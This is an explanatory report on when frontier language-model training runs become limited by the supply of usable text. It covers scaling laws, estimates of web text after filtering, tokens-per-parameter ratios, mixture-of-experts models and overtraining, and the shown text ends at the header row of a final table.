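# When data-constrained frontier training runs become economically feasible

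## What counts as a data-constrained run, and what would make one affordable

A training run is data-constrained when it needs more text than the developer can find. The term comes from work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. When the good writing runs out, the developer has to repeat it or add text that a model produced. Whether this happens at the frontier, in the largest runs anyone attempts, depends partly on the supply of text and partly on money. A run that large needs millions of chips and a buyer who thinks the result is worth the price.

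### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models read text in tokens, each a common word or a fragment of a longer one. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) put the average English token at about 0.8 words in *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast of the text supply that they revised in 2024. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training changes. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so cost depends on the number of active parameters, N. In a dense model, all parameters are active.

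Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Both describe pretraining, the stage in which the model trains on bulk text and the one affected by the shortage of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then trains the model to solve problems and be helpful. Loss does not depend on that second stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though researchers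 can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run. The standard estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make a prediction, the model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

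C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passages the model reads, usually a small share of the total in large models. D counts tokens processed, so a document that the model reads twice counts twice. A repeated token takes as much arithmetic as a fresh one, which is most of the reason data-constrained runs are unattractive.

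### The Chinchilla result

Someone with a fixed amount of compute must choose between training a larger model and using more tokens. Kaplan and his co-authors concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, with the number of tokens growing only as compute to the power 0.27. Developers largely followed this advice. Two years later, the biggest dense models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and most had been trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

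Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and reached a different answer. They fitted the loss with a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. C fixes the product of N and D, so shrinking one penalty enlarges the other, and the compute-optimal split minimizes their sum. The fitted exponents α and β are close to each other. When they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. Model size and tokens should then both grow as the square root of compute.

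The team tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but trained on far less text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became the rule of thumb, although later work disputes the number. Putting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives a handy version:

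C ≈ 0.3 × D²

Under the 2022 result, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text, up from about three and a half times under the 2020 rule. That change did a good deal to make text a plausible bottleneck. But every run behind the 2022 result used less than one epoch (a full pass over the available data), and the formula treats every token as new. It is therefore too optimistic when applied unchanged to repeated text.

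### Why text falls behind

Developers can buy more compute, but the supply of web text grows slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fourfold a year, which by the square-root rule means twice as many tokens each year. Actual datasets had been growing faster, by about 2.4 times a year according to Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated that text on the indexed web was growing by between zero and 10% a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses statistics from Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, to show that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

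Money does not buy text at nearly the same rate. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* is sceptical that large companies face a data wall, but concedes that no major areas of the textual web are left to scrape. Hiring writers is not a practical solution either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

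Good text is scarce, although raw text remains abundant (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*). Developers filter raw text hard and then deliberately repeat the best parts, so repetition alone is a poor test of shortage. A developer who shows a model an encyclopedia five times may have plenty of other text and simply prefer the encyclopedia. In mathematics, code and most languages other than English, however, there is already a shortage at modest scale.

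### Three events that forecasts confuse

"Running out of data" can mean at least three things, and they happen at very different amounts of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trillion unique tokens remain after filtering.

The first threshold is the one-pass limit, where a compute-optimal run uses all of that text exactly once. At 20 tokens per parameter, this takes 0.3 × (10¹⁴)², or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Any larger compute-optimal run is data-constrained, but repeating the text a few times may barely raise the loss. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained once on 178 billion. If four passes really do so little harm, a run can use four times the tokens and a model four times larger, which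 takes 16 times the compute, or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The repetition limit comes later, when further epochs or parameters on the same text stop lowering loss. In one set of small experiments, with 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues reached their best loss only after using several thousand times the one-pass compute. That multiple probably does not apply at the frontier. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the total benefit available from repeated text shrinks as models grow, although their largest model had only 600 million parameters. Researchers also disagree about what happens at the limit. In the 2023 formula, the value of further repetition falls to zero, whereas Lovelace and colleagues found that loss starts to rise, and rises more with each extra epoch.

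Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a run using the full stock of text on the indexed web would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is an "effective" stock: they started from a raw estimate of 510 trillion tokens, removed the poor text, and scaled up the rest to allow for several epochs. In the illustration, four passes over 100 trillion good tokens give the same token count and compute. People often quote this estimate as the point when AI runs out of text, but data constraint starts at one-sixteenth of that compute, which is two years earlier at fourfold annual growth. Developers may never train on everything in the index, since they throw most of it away.

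Many current models are well below all three. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A dense model trained with that much compute at the Chinchilla ratio needs about 18 trillion tokens. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to need more text for the same compute, so 18 trillion is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

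### Three tests of feasibility

For a forecast, a run is economically feasible if enough usable chips exist, the cost fits one developer's budget, and the expected gain is greater than the money would bring in other uses. The run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP shows that a run can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that such a run would occupy 3.7 million GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, for about 100 days and draw around 10 gigawatts. This assumes 30% utilization, meaning that the chips average 30% of their peak speed. When Epoch AI made the estimate, that was roughly as many AI chips as were deployed in the world. The run was still impossible because those chips were spread across many buildings and owners. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according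 to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which estimates that adding the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. This obstacle is shrinking, because the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Whether a run passes the budget test depends on the year. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, priced the frontier training systems of 2024 at $4–5 billion and those of 2026 at $22–28 billion. On the same trend, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion and could carry out the run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. He considered that borderline plausible, but thought the $770 billion implied for 2030 was out of reach unless AI had become a far bigger business by then. A single run costs much less than the whole system, because it uses the hardware for only a few months and the owner can then use it for other work.

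A developer who built the $140 billion system would have enough chips and, just about, enough money for the run, but the expected gain could still be too small to justify it. Nesov calculates that a mixture-of-experts model with one in 32 of its parameters active would need 1,400 trillion tokens at this scale. A developer with 100 trillion would have to repeat them 14 times, which he expects to work poorly. He thinks the owner would probably use the compute for something else, such as training on video, in which case the shortage of text would prevent the run rather than produce a disappointing model.

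Even with unlimited fresh text, ten times the compute lowers loss by only about 11%, according to the fit that Kaplan and colleagues made in 2020, and no one has a dependable rate for converting loss into revenue. The compute also has other good uses. One is serving customers, whose demand for model output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to meet it, Epoch AI reports. Interconnects expects that when a cluster has more compute than the available text can use, the spare compute will go to synthetic data or to longer answers from existing models. Epoch AI also points out that a developer who buys chips now gives up the better ones that the same money would buy later.

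### What a forecast has to estimate

A forecast needs the following quantities, and each builds on the ones before it:

1. The number of unique tokens, U, that remain after filtering.
2. The tokens per parameter, r, that a frontier run will use. Together with U this fixes the one-pass limit, at 6U²/r FLOP.
3. The value of a repeated token compared with a fresh one, which determines how far beyond that limit a run can usefully go.
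4. The value of a synthetic token, and the cost of making it.
5. The dollar cost of a run of the resulting size, given the price-performance of chips, their utilization and the price of energy.
6. The most that one developer can raise and would choose to spend on a single run.
7. The growth rates of training compute and budgets, which turn the distance from today's runs into a date.

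## How much usable text exists

Nobody can directly count U, the number of unique tokens left after filtering. Most discussion still starts from the estimate that Villalobos and colleagues revised in 2024. That estimate predates the large open datasets of 2025 and 2026, so it is best treated as a baseline to check against them.

### Counting the web

The estimate begins with the number of pages in Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues inferred from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 200 million results for it. The index should then hold about 200 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The rest is arithmetic:

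raw tokens = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher because the calculation used a range for each input and the ranges are lopsided. Common Crawl, with about 75 billion unique addresses, holds an estimated 130 trillion tokens. The whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, holds an estimated 3,100 trillion, based on the number of internet users and how much they write.

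The page count is the weakest input. Google's API reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page, and the estimate relies on the larger numbers. The method also implies that the index has barely grown in a decade, which is odd because people keep adding pages. Pages going offline may offset the new ones, or Google may keep its index at a fixed size.

### From raw text to an effective stock

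Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that a developer could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Work by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repetition could increase the filtered dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15, but the top of that range requires an impractical number of epochs, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at five.

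The estimated effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. It is projected to be 400 trillion tokens in 2028, which is the figure associated with a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

If 20% of the 510 trillion raw tokens are usable, about 100 trillion unique tokens remain, and this is the value of U that a forecast needs. The 300 trillion total already includes a factor of three for repetition, so a forecaster who uses it as U and then allows for four epochs counts repetition twice. Because the one-pass limit rises with the square of U, using 300 trillion instead of 100 trillion makes the limit nine times too high.

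In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 10 trillion high-quality tokens. The estimate was low because they assumed that good training text was half web pages and half curated material, such as books and scientific papers, and curated material is scarce. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which Villalobos and colleagues say raised their estimate fivefold. Allowing for several epochs raised it by a further factor of two to five. Both increases came from new judgments about which text is usable and how often, rather than from finding more text, and those judgments could change again.

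### What filtering removes

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the effect of filtering on Common Crawl in unusual detail. The team started with 104 crawls, running to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After removing spam, adult sites, repetitive or badly formed text and everything not in English | 38.8 billion |
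| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |

Less than 4% of the documents survived, and they held about 8 trillion tokens. That rate does not apply to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web. Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, so two-thirds of the documents that passed the initial filters were exact copies, while the estimate for the index counts each page once.

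A fairer comparison uses the 130 trillion tokens in Common Crawl's unique addresses. About 45% of its pages are in English, or roughly 60 trillion tokens. The 8 trillion that survived are about 14% of that, near the bottom of the 10–40% range. If 14% of the indexed web is usable, U is about 70 trillion.

Other teams get different totals from the same archive. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) contains 24 trillion tokens, and FineWeb, a widely used open dataset, contains 15 trillion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a version of Common Crawl that covers everything before 2023 and holds 240 trillion raw tokens, including repeat crawls of the same pages. In the paper's sample, a standard set of rules for removing junk kept 13% of the tokens. A stricter pipeline, which also removes duplicates and keeps only text that a quality classifier rates highly, kept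 about 2%. Those shares of the full 240 trillion tokens would be about 31 trillion and 5 trillion.

Token counts also depend on the software used to extract text from web pages, and a raw count partly reflects how many menus and page footers that software kept. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens per crawl with a simple extraction method and 45 billion with a more selective one. In *AICC* (2025), text from two extraction tools went through identical filters, which left 372 billion tokens from one tool and 317 billion from the other.

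How strictly developers should filter also depends on how much compute they have. Mohri and colleagues trained models on small random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. The smallest models generally did better with filtering, but on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter once they had trained for long enough. The researchers predict that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the 13% subset at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 20 times the compute of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run, and the prediction extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive. Developers will probably still filter for the runs considered here, but they may filter less strictly as compute grows, which would raise U.

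New crawls will add less human writing than their size suggests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, the share of pages without such text fell from about 84% to 76% over the preceding year. Even if the total number of pages had grown by 10%, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered, the number of pages without AI text would have stayed flat. AI text is less common on well-connected sites, appearing on 12% of pages in the most central group of sites and 28% in the least central. Older crawls remain available, so the existing stock of human text does not shrink.

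The filtered, unique token count is the right measure for both the one-pass limit and the repetition limit. The effective stock of 300–400 trillion tokens applies only to a run that uses up the whole indexed web. Raw counts apply to none of these three cases unless developers stop filtering.

### What developers have disclosed

The largest training sets that developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 had 30 to 40 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, including images. DeepSeek used 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Many other open models used considerably less, including *Kimi K2* (2025) with 15.5 trillion, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) with 20.7 trillion and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) with about 20 trillion.

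Reported training token counts usually measure the tokens a model processed, including repeats, rather than the number of unique tokens, U. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil model, separates the tokens each source holds after cleaning, the unique tokens in the final dataset, and the tokens drawn in training with repeats included. Larger developers are often vaguer. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) reports 23.5 trillion training tokens, but these include two samples of 10 trillion tokens each from the same source corpus, and the samples may overlap. The dataset sizes on Our World in Data (2026), which come from Epoch AI, count each item once however often the model sees it, so two tables can correctly give different sizes for the same model.

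Some of the tokens are also synthetic. JoyAI-LLM Flash used large amounts of machine-written text. Web data made up nearly half of the mix in Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training phase, and it combines filtered pages with synthetic ones. Adding datasets together would not solve this, because developers share sources and some text would be counted more than once. About 70% of the data for *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nvidia's open collection. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer packs more text into each token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be over 15 trillion with the tokenizers it was compared with.

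The sizes of disclosed datasets are better treated as a lower bound on the supply of usable text than as an upper bound, though the bound is slightly uncertain because the datasets include repeated and synthetic text. The Olmo 3 team collected 9.3 trillion tokens and built a training mix of 5.9 trillion. They used only about a third of their web documents, yet repeated their mathematical web pages more than four times on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is far below the compute at which even 40 trillion tokens would limit a compute-optimal run, so the size of its dataset is weak evidence of how much more text DeepSeek could have found.

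### Access and price

Some existing text may be off limits to developers. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, though compliance is voluntary. Blocking has also become easier. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking mostly threatens the supply of new text, since developers already have copies of older text. Crawlers that follow the rules can still collect a lot. The Olmo 3 team obeyed robots.txt, bypassed no paywalls and gathered 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, which yielded 972 billion tokens after filtering.

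A developer who used only public-domain and openly licensed text would have far less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects 8 terabytes of such text, or about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each, before further filtering. If courts or legislators required permission for everything else, U would fall more than it could from any of the technical choices above.

Developers can also pay for text. Interconnects reports a rumour that Reddit's data contracts cost about $60 million a year, and argues that such deals are mainly protection against lawsuits. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit contains roughly 600 billion tokens of text, so a year's access would cost about $100 per million tokens.

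Whether that is expensive depends on the size of the model. LLaDA MoE v2, with about 3 billion active parameters, took 460,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) assumes a rental price of $2.50–3.00 an hour, which puts the compute cost at about five cents per million tokens. Reddit's price is far too high for a developer at that scale. For the run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, renting 3.7 million GPUs for 100 days at the same hourly price would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $60 per million tokens processed. Fresh text at $100 per million tokens would cost about as much as the compute needed to train on it twice.

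Books can cost much more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. Villalobos and colleagues analysed a sample of books that averaged around 140,000 tokens each, which puts the settlement at about $21,000 per million tokens. That figure reflects a piracy settlement rather than a market rate. Buying books at $20 each would cost about $140 per million tokens, plus the cost of scanning them.

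A developer who can afford a frontier run can probably afford to license text, but there isn't much to license. Tramel roughly estimates that social media and forums could supply 1–2 trillion tokens, and publishers of news, books and academic work another 0.1–1 trillion. At Reddit's price, all of it would cost about $300 million a year, little more than 1% of the rental bill for the large run. Even all the world's books would not transform the supply. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) cites an estimate that they contain 16 trillion words, or about 20 trillion tokens, and no developer is likely to obtain them all.

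### What private text could add

Private accounts hold far more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. They scaled these up by each platform's share of web traffic and estimated that closed platforms hold about 1,000 trillion tokens in total, to within a factor of ten. Messaging apps may hold as much again. Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words each. Email could add hundreds of trillions of tokens a year, even if only one email in ten is original.

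Very little of this private text belongs in U. Users never agreed to its use for training, training on private messages would invite lawsuits, and a typical Facebook comment is about 26 tokens long, which gives a model little to learn from. The text is also split among competing companies, so no single run could use all of it; at most, a company might train on text from its own platform. Facebook's posts are probably less useful than ordinary web pages, but if they were equally useful, the 10–40% rule would give Meta another 10–40 trillion tokens. Even if developers could use all the private text, Villalobos and colleagues think it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

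### Three values for U

These figures support a wide range. The last column applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Case | Unique tokens, U | What it assumes | One-pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 trillion | A developer can get little more than the largest disclosed training sets | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Central | 100 trillion | A developer crawls most of the indexed web and keeps about 20% of it | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
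| High | 300 trillion | Looser filters keep 40% or more, and the developer adds books and text from its own platforms | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The high value happens to equal the effective stock of 300 trillion, but here every token is unique and repetition would come on top.

The central value is a reasonable default, though the evidence suggests a slightly lower one. The losses in Olmo 3 point to about 70 trillion tokens, assuming a developer can crawl over three times as many pages as Common Crawl has. No one has published a dataset built from a crawl that large. Google could plausibly run one, since it already has a crawler for its search engine. A small laboratory that relies on Common Crawl may have only 10 to 25 trillion good tokens, which is below even the low case.

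Between the low and high cases the one-pass limit rises 56-fold, which is nearly three years of growth at the fourfold annual rate.

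## How many tokens a training run needs

Whether 100 trillion tokens is enough for a training run depends on the run's compute, C, and on r, the number of tokens it processes per active parameter. The value of r is poorly known. For dense models trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, extrapolations from different developers' experiments range from 12 to 154.

### From compute to tokens

A model that trains on D tokens at r tokens per parameter has N = D/r active parameters. Putting that into C ≈ 6ND gives the compute that a given amount of text can absorb:

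C = 6D²/r

Solving for D gives the text that a given amount of compute calls for:

D = √(Cr/6)

For example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens at r = 20 and 158 trillion at r = 150. Setting D in the first formula to U, the number of unique tokens available, gives the one-pass limit.

D is squared because a developer who finds twice as much text will also want a model twice as large, and training that model on all the text takes four times the compute. A forecaster who overestimates U by 30% will therefore overestimate the one-pass limit by 69%. The limit is inversely proportional to r, so overestimating r makes it too low. If training compute grows fourfold a year, doubling U delays the date when runs reach the limit by a year, while doubling r brings it forward by six months.

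U and r must also be measured with the same tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) expresses the best amount of data in bytes of text per parameter. For a given number of bytes, a tokenizer that packs more text into each token lowers both U and r.

### Why the ratio for dense models is uncertain

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter rests on experiments of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a forecast has to carry it about a million times further. What happens to the ratio on the way depends on an exponent, b. If the optimal number of tokens grows as C^b, the optimal number of parameters grows as C^(1−b), and so

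r ∝ C^(2b−1)

At b = 0.50 the ratio doesn't change with compute. At 0.53 it rises by a factor of 2.3 over a millionfold increase in compute, and at 0.47 it falls by the same factor. Differences in b that look negligible in a small experiment therefore matter a good deal at the frontier.

Nesov compared several fits in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*. They are now historical, but people still quote them. The last column of the table below extrapolates each fit to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

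| Fit | Largest experiments (FLOP) | b | r at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | r at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.47 | 12 | 9 |
| Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | 10²² | 0.53 | 41 | 53 |
| Imbue (a start-up), 2024 | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.59 | 154 | 335 |

Some of this spread is statistical noise. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The third method, which fits the whole loss formula at once, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, even though the team trained Chinchilla at 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Its corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The standard error on the exponent in that fit is 0.018, which moves r by a factor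 of 1.6 in either direction over a millionfold increase in compute.

The Llama 3 figure has a different problem. Meta used the second Chinchilla method, in which researchers train models of several sizes at each compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the optimum. The true curve isn't a parabola, so the method gives the wrong optimum when the tested sizes aren't centred on the best one. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted Meta's data points, fitted the full loss formula to them and concluded that the parabolas had overstated the optimal number of tokens by about 60% at the scale of Llama 3's largest model. At fixed compute r is proportional to the square of D, so this correction would cut the ratio from 41 to about 16. That removes much of the evidence that the ratio for dense models had doubled since Chinchilla.

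The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the training data. DeepSeek found that it is lower for higher-quality text, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. Stricter filtering would then reduce both U and r, and the lower r would partly offset the effect of the lower U on the one-pass limit. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a clearly lower loss at 150 tokens per parameter than at 20 in an experiment at 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a frontier model trained on a lot of code may need more tokens than results on ordinary prose suggest.

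### Recent fits disagree about the direction

Newer studies have more data and better formulas, but they have not settled the question. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Farseer, a scaling law that researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and several universities developed by training about 1,000 models. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, Farseer allows the benefit of extra text to vary with model size. It predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%, although the largest model used in the fit had 6.4 billion parameters. It also implies that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and that the optimal ratio rises steadily with compute beyond that range.

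Researchers at Meta took 404 of the Farseer runs and got the opposite trend. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the two Chinchilla penalties to a power, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Values of k below 1 fit the data better, and they imply that adding parameters and text together helps more than the Chinchilla formula predicts. When the new formula is fitted to the Farseer runs, the ratio r falls with compute, in proportion to compute to the power −0.11. A formula-free estimate from the measured losses also shows r falling, whereas an ordinary Chinchilla fit to the same runs shows it rising slightly. At ten times the compute of the experiments, the two formulas' recommendations already differ by a factor of about ten. On Meta's set of 134 runs, however, the new formula shows r rising, so the team concluded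 that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents in the loss formula are one-third, which would keep r constant at every scale. It finds that these exponents fit both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data well.

So researchers have used overlapping sets of runs to argue that the ratio rises, falls and stays the same. They can reach different conclusions because small experiments constrain the answer weakly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that 13 of 24 published experimental designs covered too narrow a range of ratios to extrapolate reliably. For a dense model trained mainly on web text, 20 tokens per parameter is still a sensible default, but values from 10 to 60 are plausible at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a single fit is not enough to establish a trend.

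### Why mixture-of-experts models want more text

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The unused experts add almost no computation for that token, but they still give the model more room to store what it learns. Such a model can match a dense one while using fewer active parameters, so the same amount of compute can process more tokens.

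Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured this at Apple in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They trained models with budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP and varied the share of inactive experts from zero to 98%. At every budget, the best sparse model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss than the best dense model. They also checked that six times active parameters times tokens remains a good estimate of compute for these models.

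The study's text gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which has to be read from the charts. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates from those charts that the optimal number of tokens per active parameter is about three times the dense value when one expert in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is. These figures are approximate because the experiments tested inactive shares of 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which don't exactly match either case.

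At fixed compute, D grows with the square root of r. The model with one expert in eight active has three times the ratio of a dense model, so it needs about 1.7 times as many tokens. The model with one in 32 active has six times the ratio and needs about 2.4 times as many tokens. Nesov multiplied Llama 3's ratio of about 40 by three and six, which gave 120 and 240. Starting from 20 gives 60 and 120, which looks more likely because the refit of Meta's data supports the lower starting point. The multipliers could grow with compute, though, because Abnar and colleagues found that the optimal number of active parameters fell faster with sparsity at larger budgets.

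Hardware limits how sparse developers can make their models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters, then checked their method's choices by training models with up to 250 billion. When they counted only arithmetic, the sparsest model was always best. But sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, and models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could not finish the planned training in five days on a small cluster. The best model for that cluster was less sparse than the arithmetic suggested. A forecast that assumes ever sparser models, and therefore an ever higher r, would probably overstate the demand for text.

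### Overtraining

All of these ratios minimize loss for a fixed training budget, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in that sense. A developer also pays to run the model after training, and larger models cost more to run. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text so that it reaches the same quality but costs less to use.

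Using a model takes only the 2N operations per token needed for prediction, so over its lifetime, a model that trains on D tokens and serves T tokens to users takes roughly

6ND + 2NT

Serving therefore uses as much compute as training once users have consumed three times as many tokens as the model trained on. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares two models that reach the same loss, assuming 200 billion tokens of use. One has 7 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens, and the other has 5.4 billion parameters and 367 billion training tokens. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train, but 2.6% less for training and use combined. This saving is small given that it requires a third more training text, but it grows with use.

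Overtraining is also fairly cheap. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, training at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, with the same compute, produces a model about a third as large. Its loss is what an optimal run would have reached with 37% less compute. For a heavily used product, that one-time training cost is easily worth accepting because it cuts the cost of every later token by about two-thirds.

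Demand jumped after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers responded with smaller models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and speeds that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4. The incentive to keep models small is stronger when they reason at length before answering or write training data, because both uses require generating many more tokens. Erdil expected sizes to grow again, partly because demand was unlikely to surge as quickly a second time.

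DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which combines sparsity with overtraining, trained on about 670 tokens for each of its 49 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Smaller models can therefore run short of text long before the largest ones do, on budgets that several companies already have.

The ratio that matters for frontier runs is the one developers choose for their largest model. Czech and colleagues say that developers still frequently train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal ratio and overtrain the smaller ones. The large model can also help train the smaller ones, which then get most of the use. DeepSeek's ratio of 670 is probably too pessimistic for a frontier run, but 20 is too optimistic if the model is sparse or will have many users.

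### The one-pass limit

The table applies 6U²/r to the low, central and high estimates of the text supply. A ratio r of 20 represents a dense model at the Chinchilla optimum. The middle column represents a model with one expert in eight active, starting from the same optimum. A ratio of 150 could describe a slightly overtrained model with one expert in 32 active, or a less sparse model that is more overtrained.

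| Unique tokens, U | r = 20 | r = 60 | r = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
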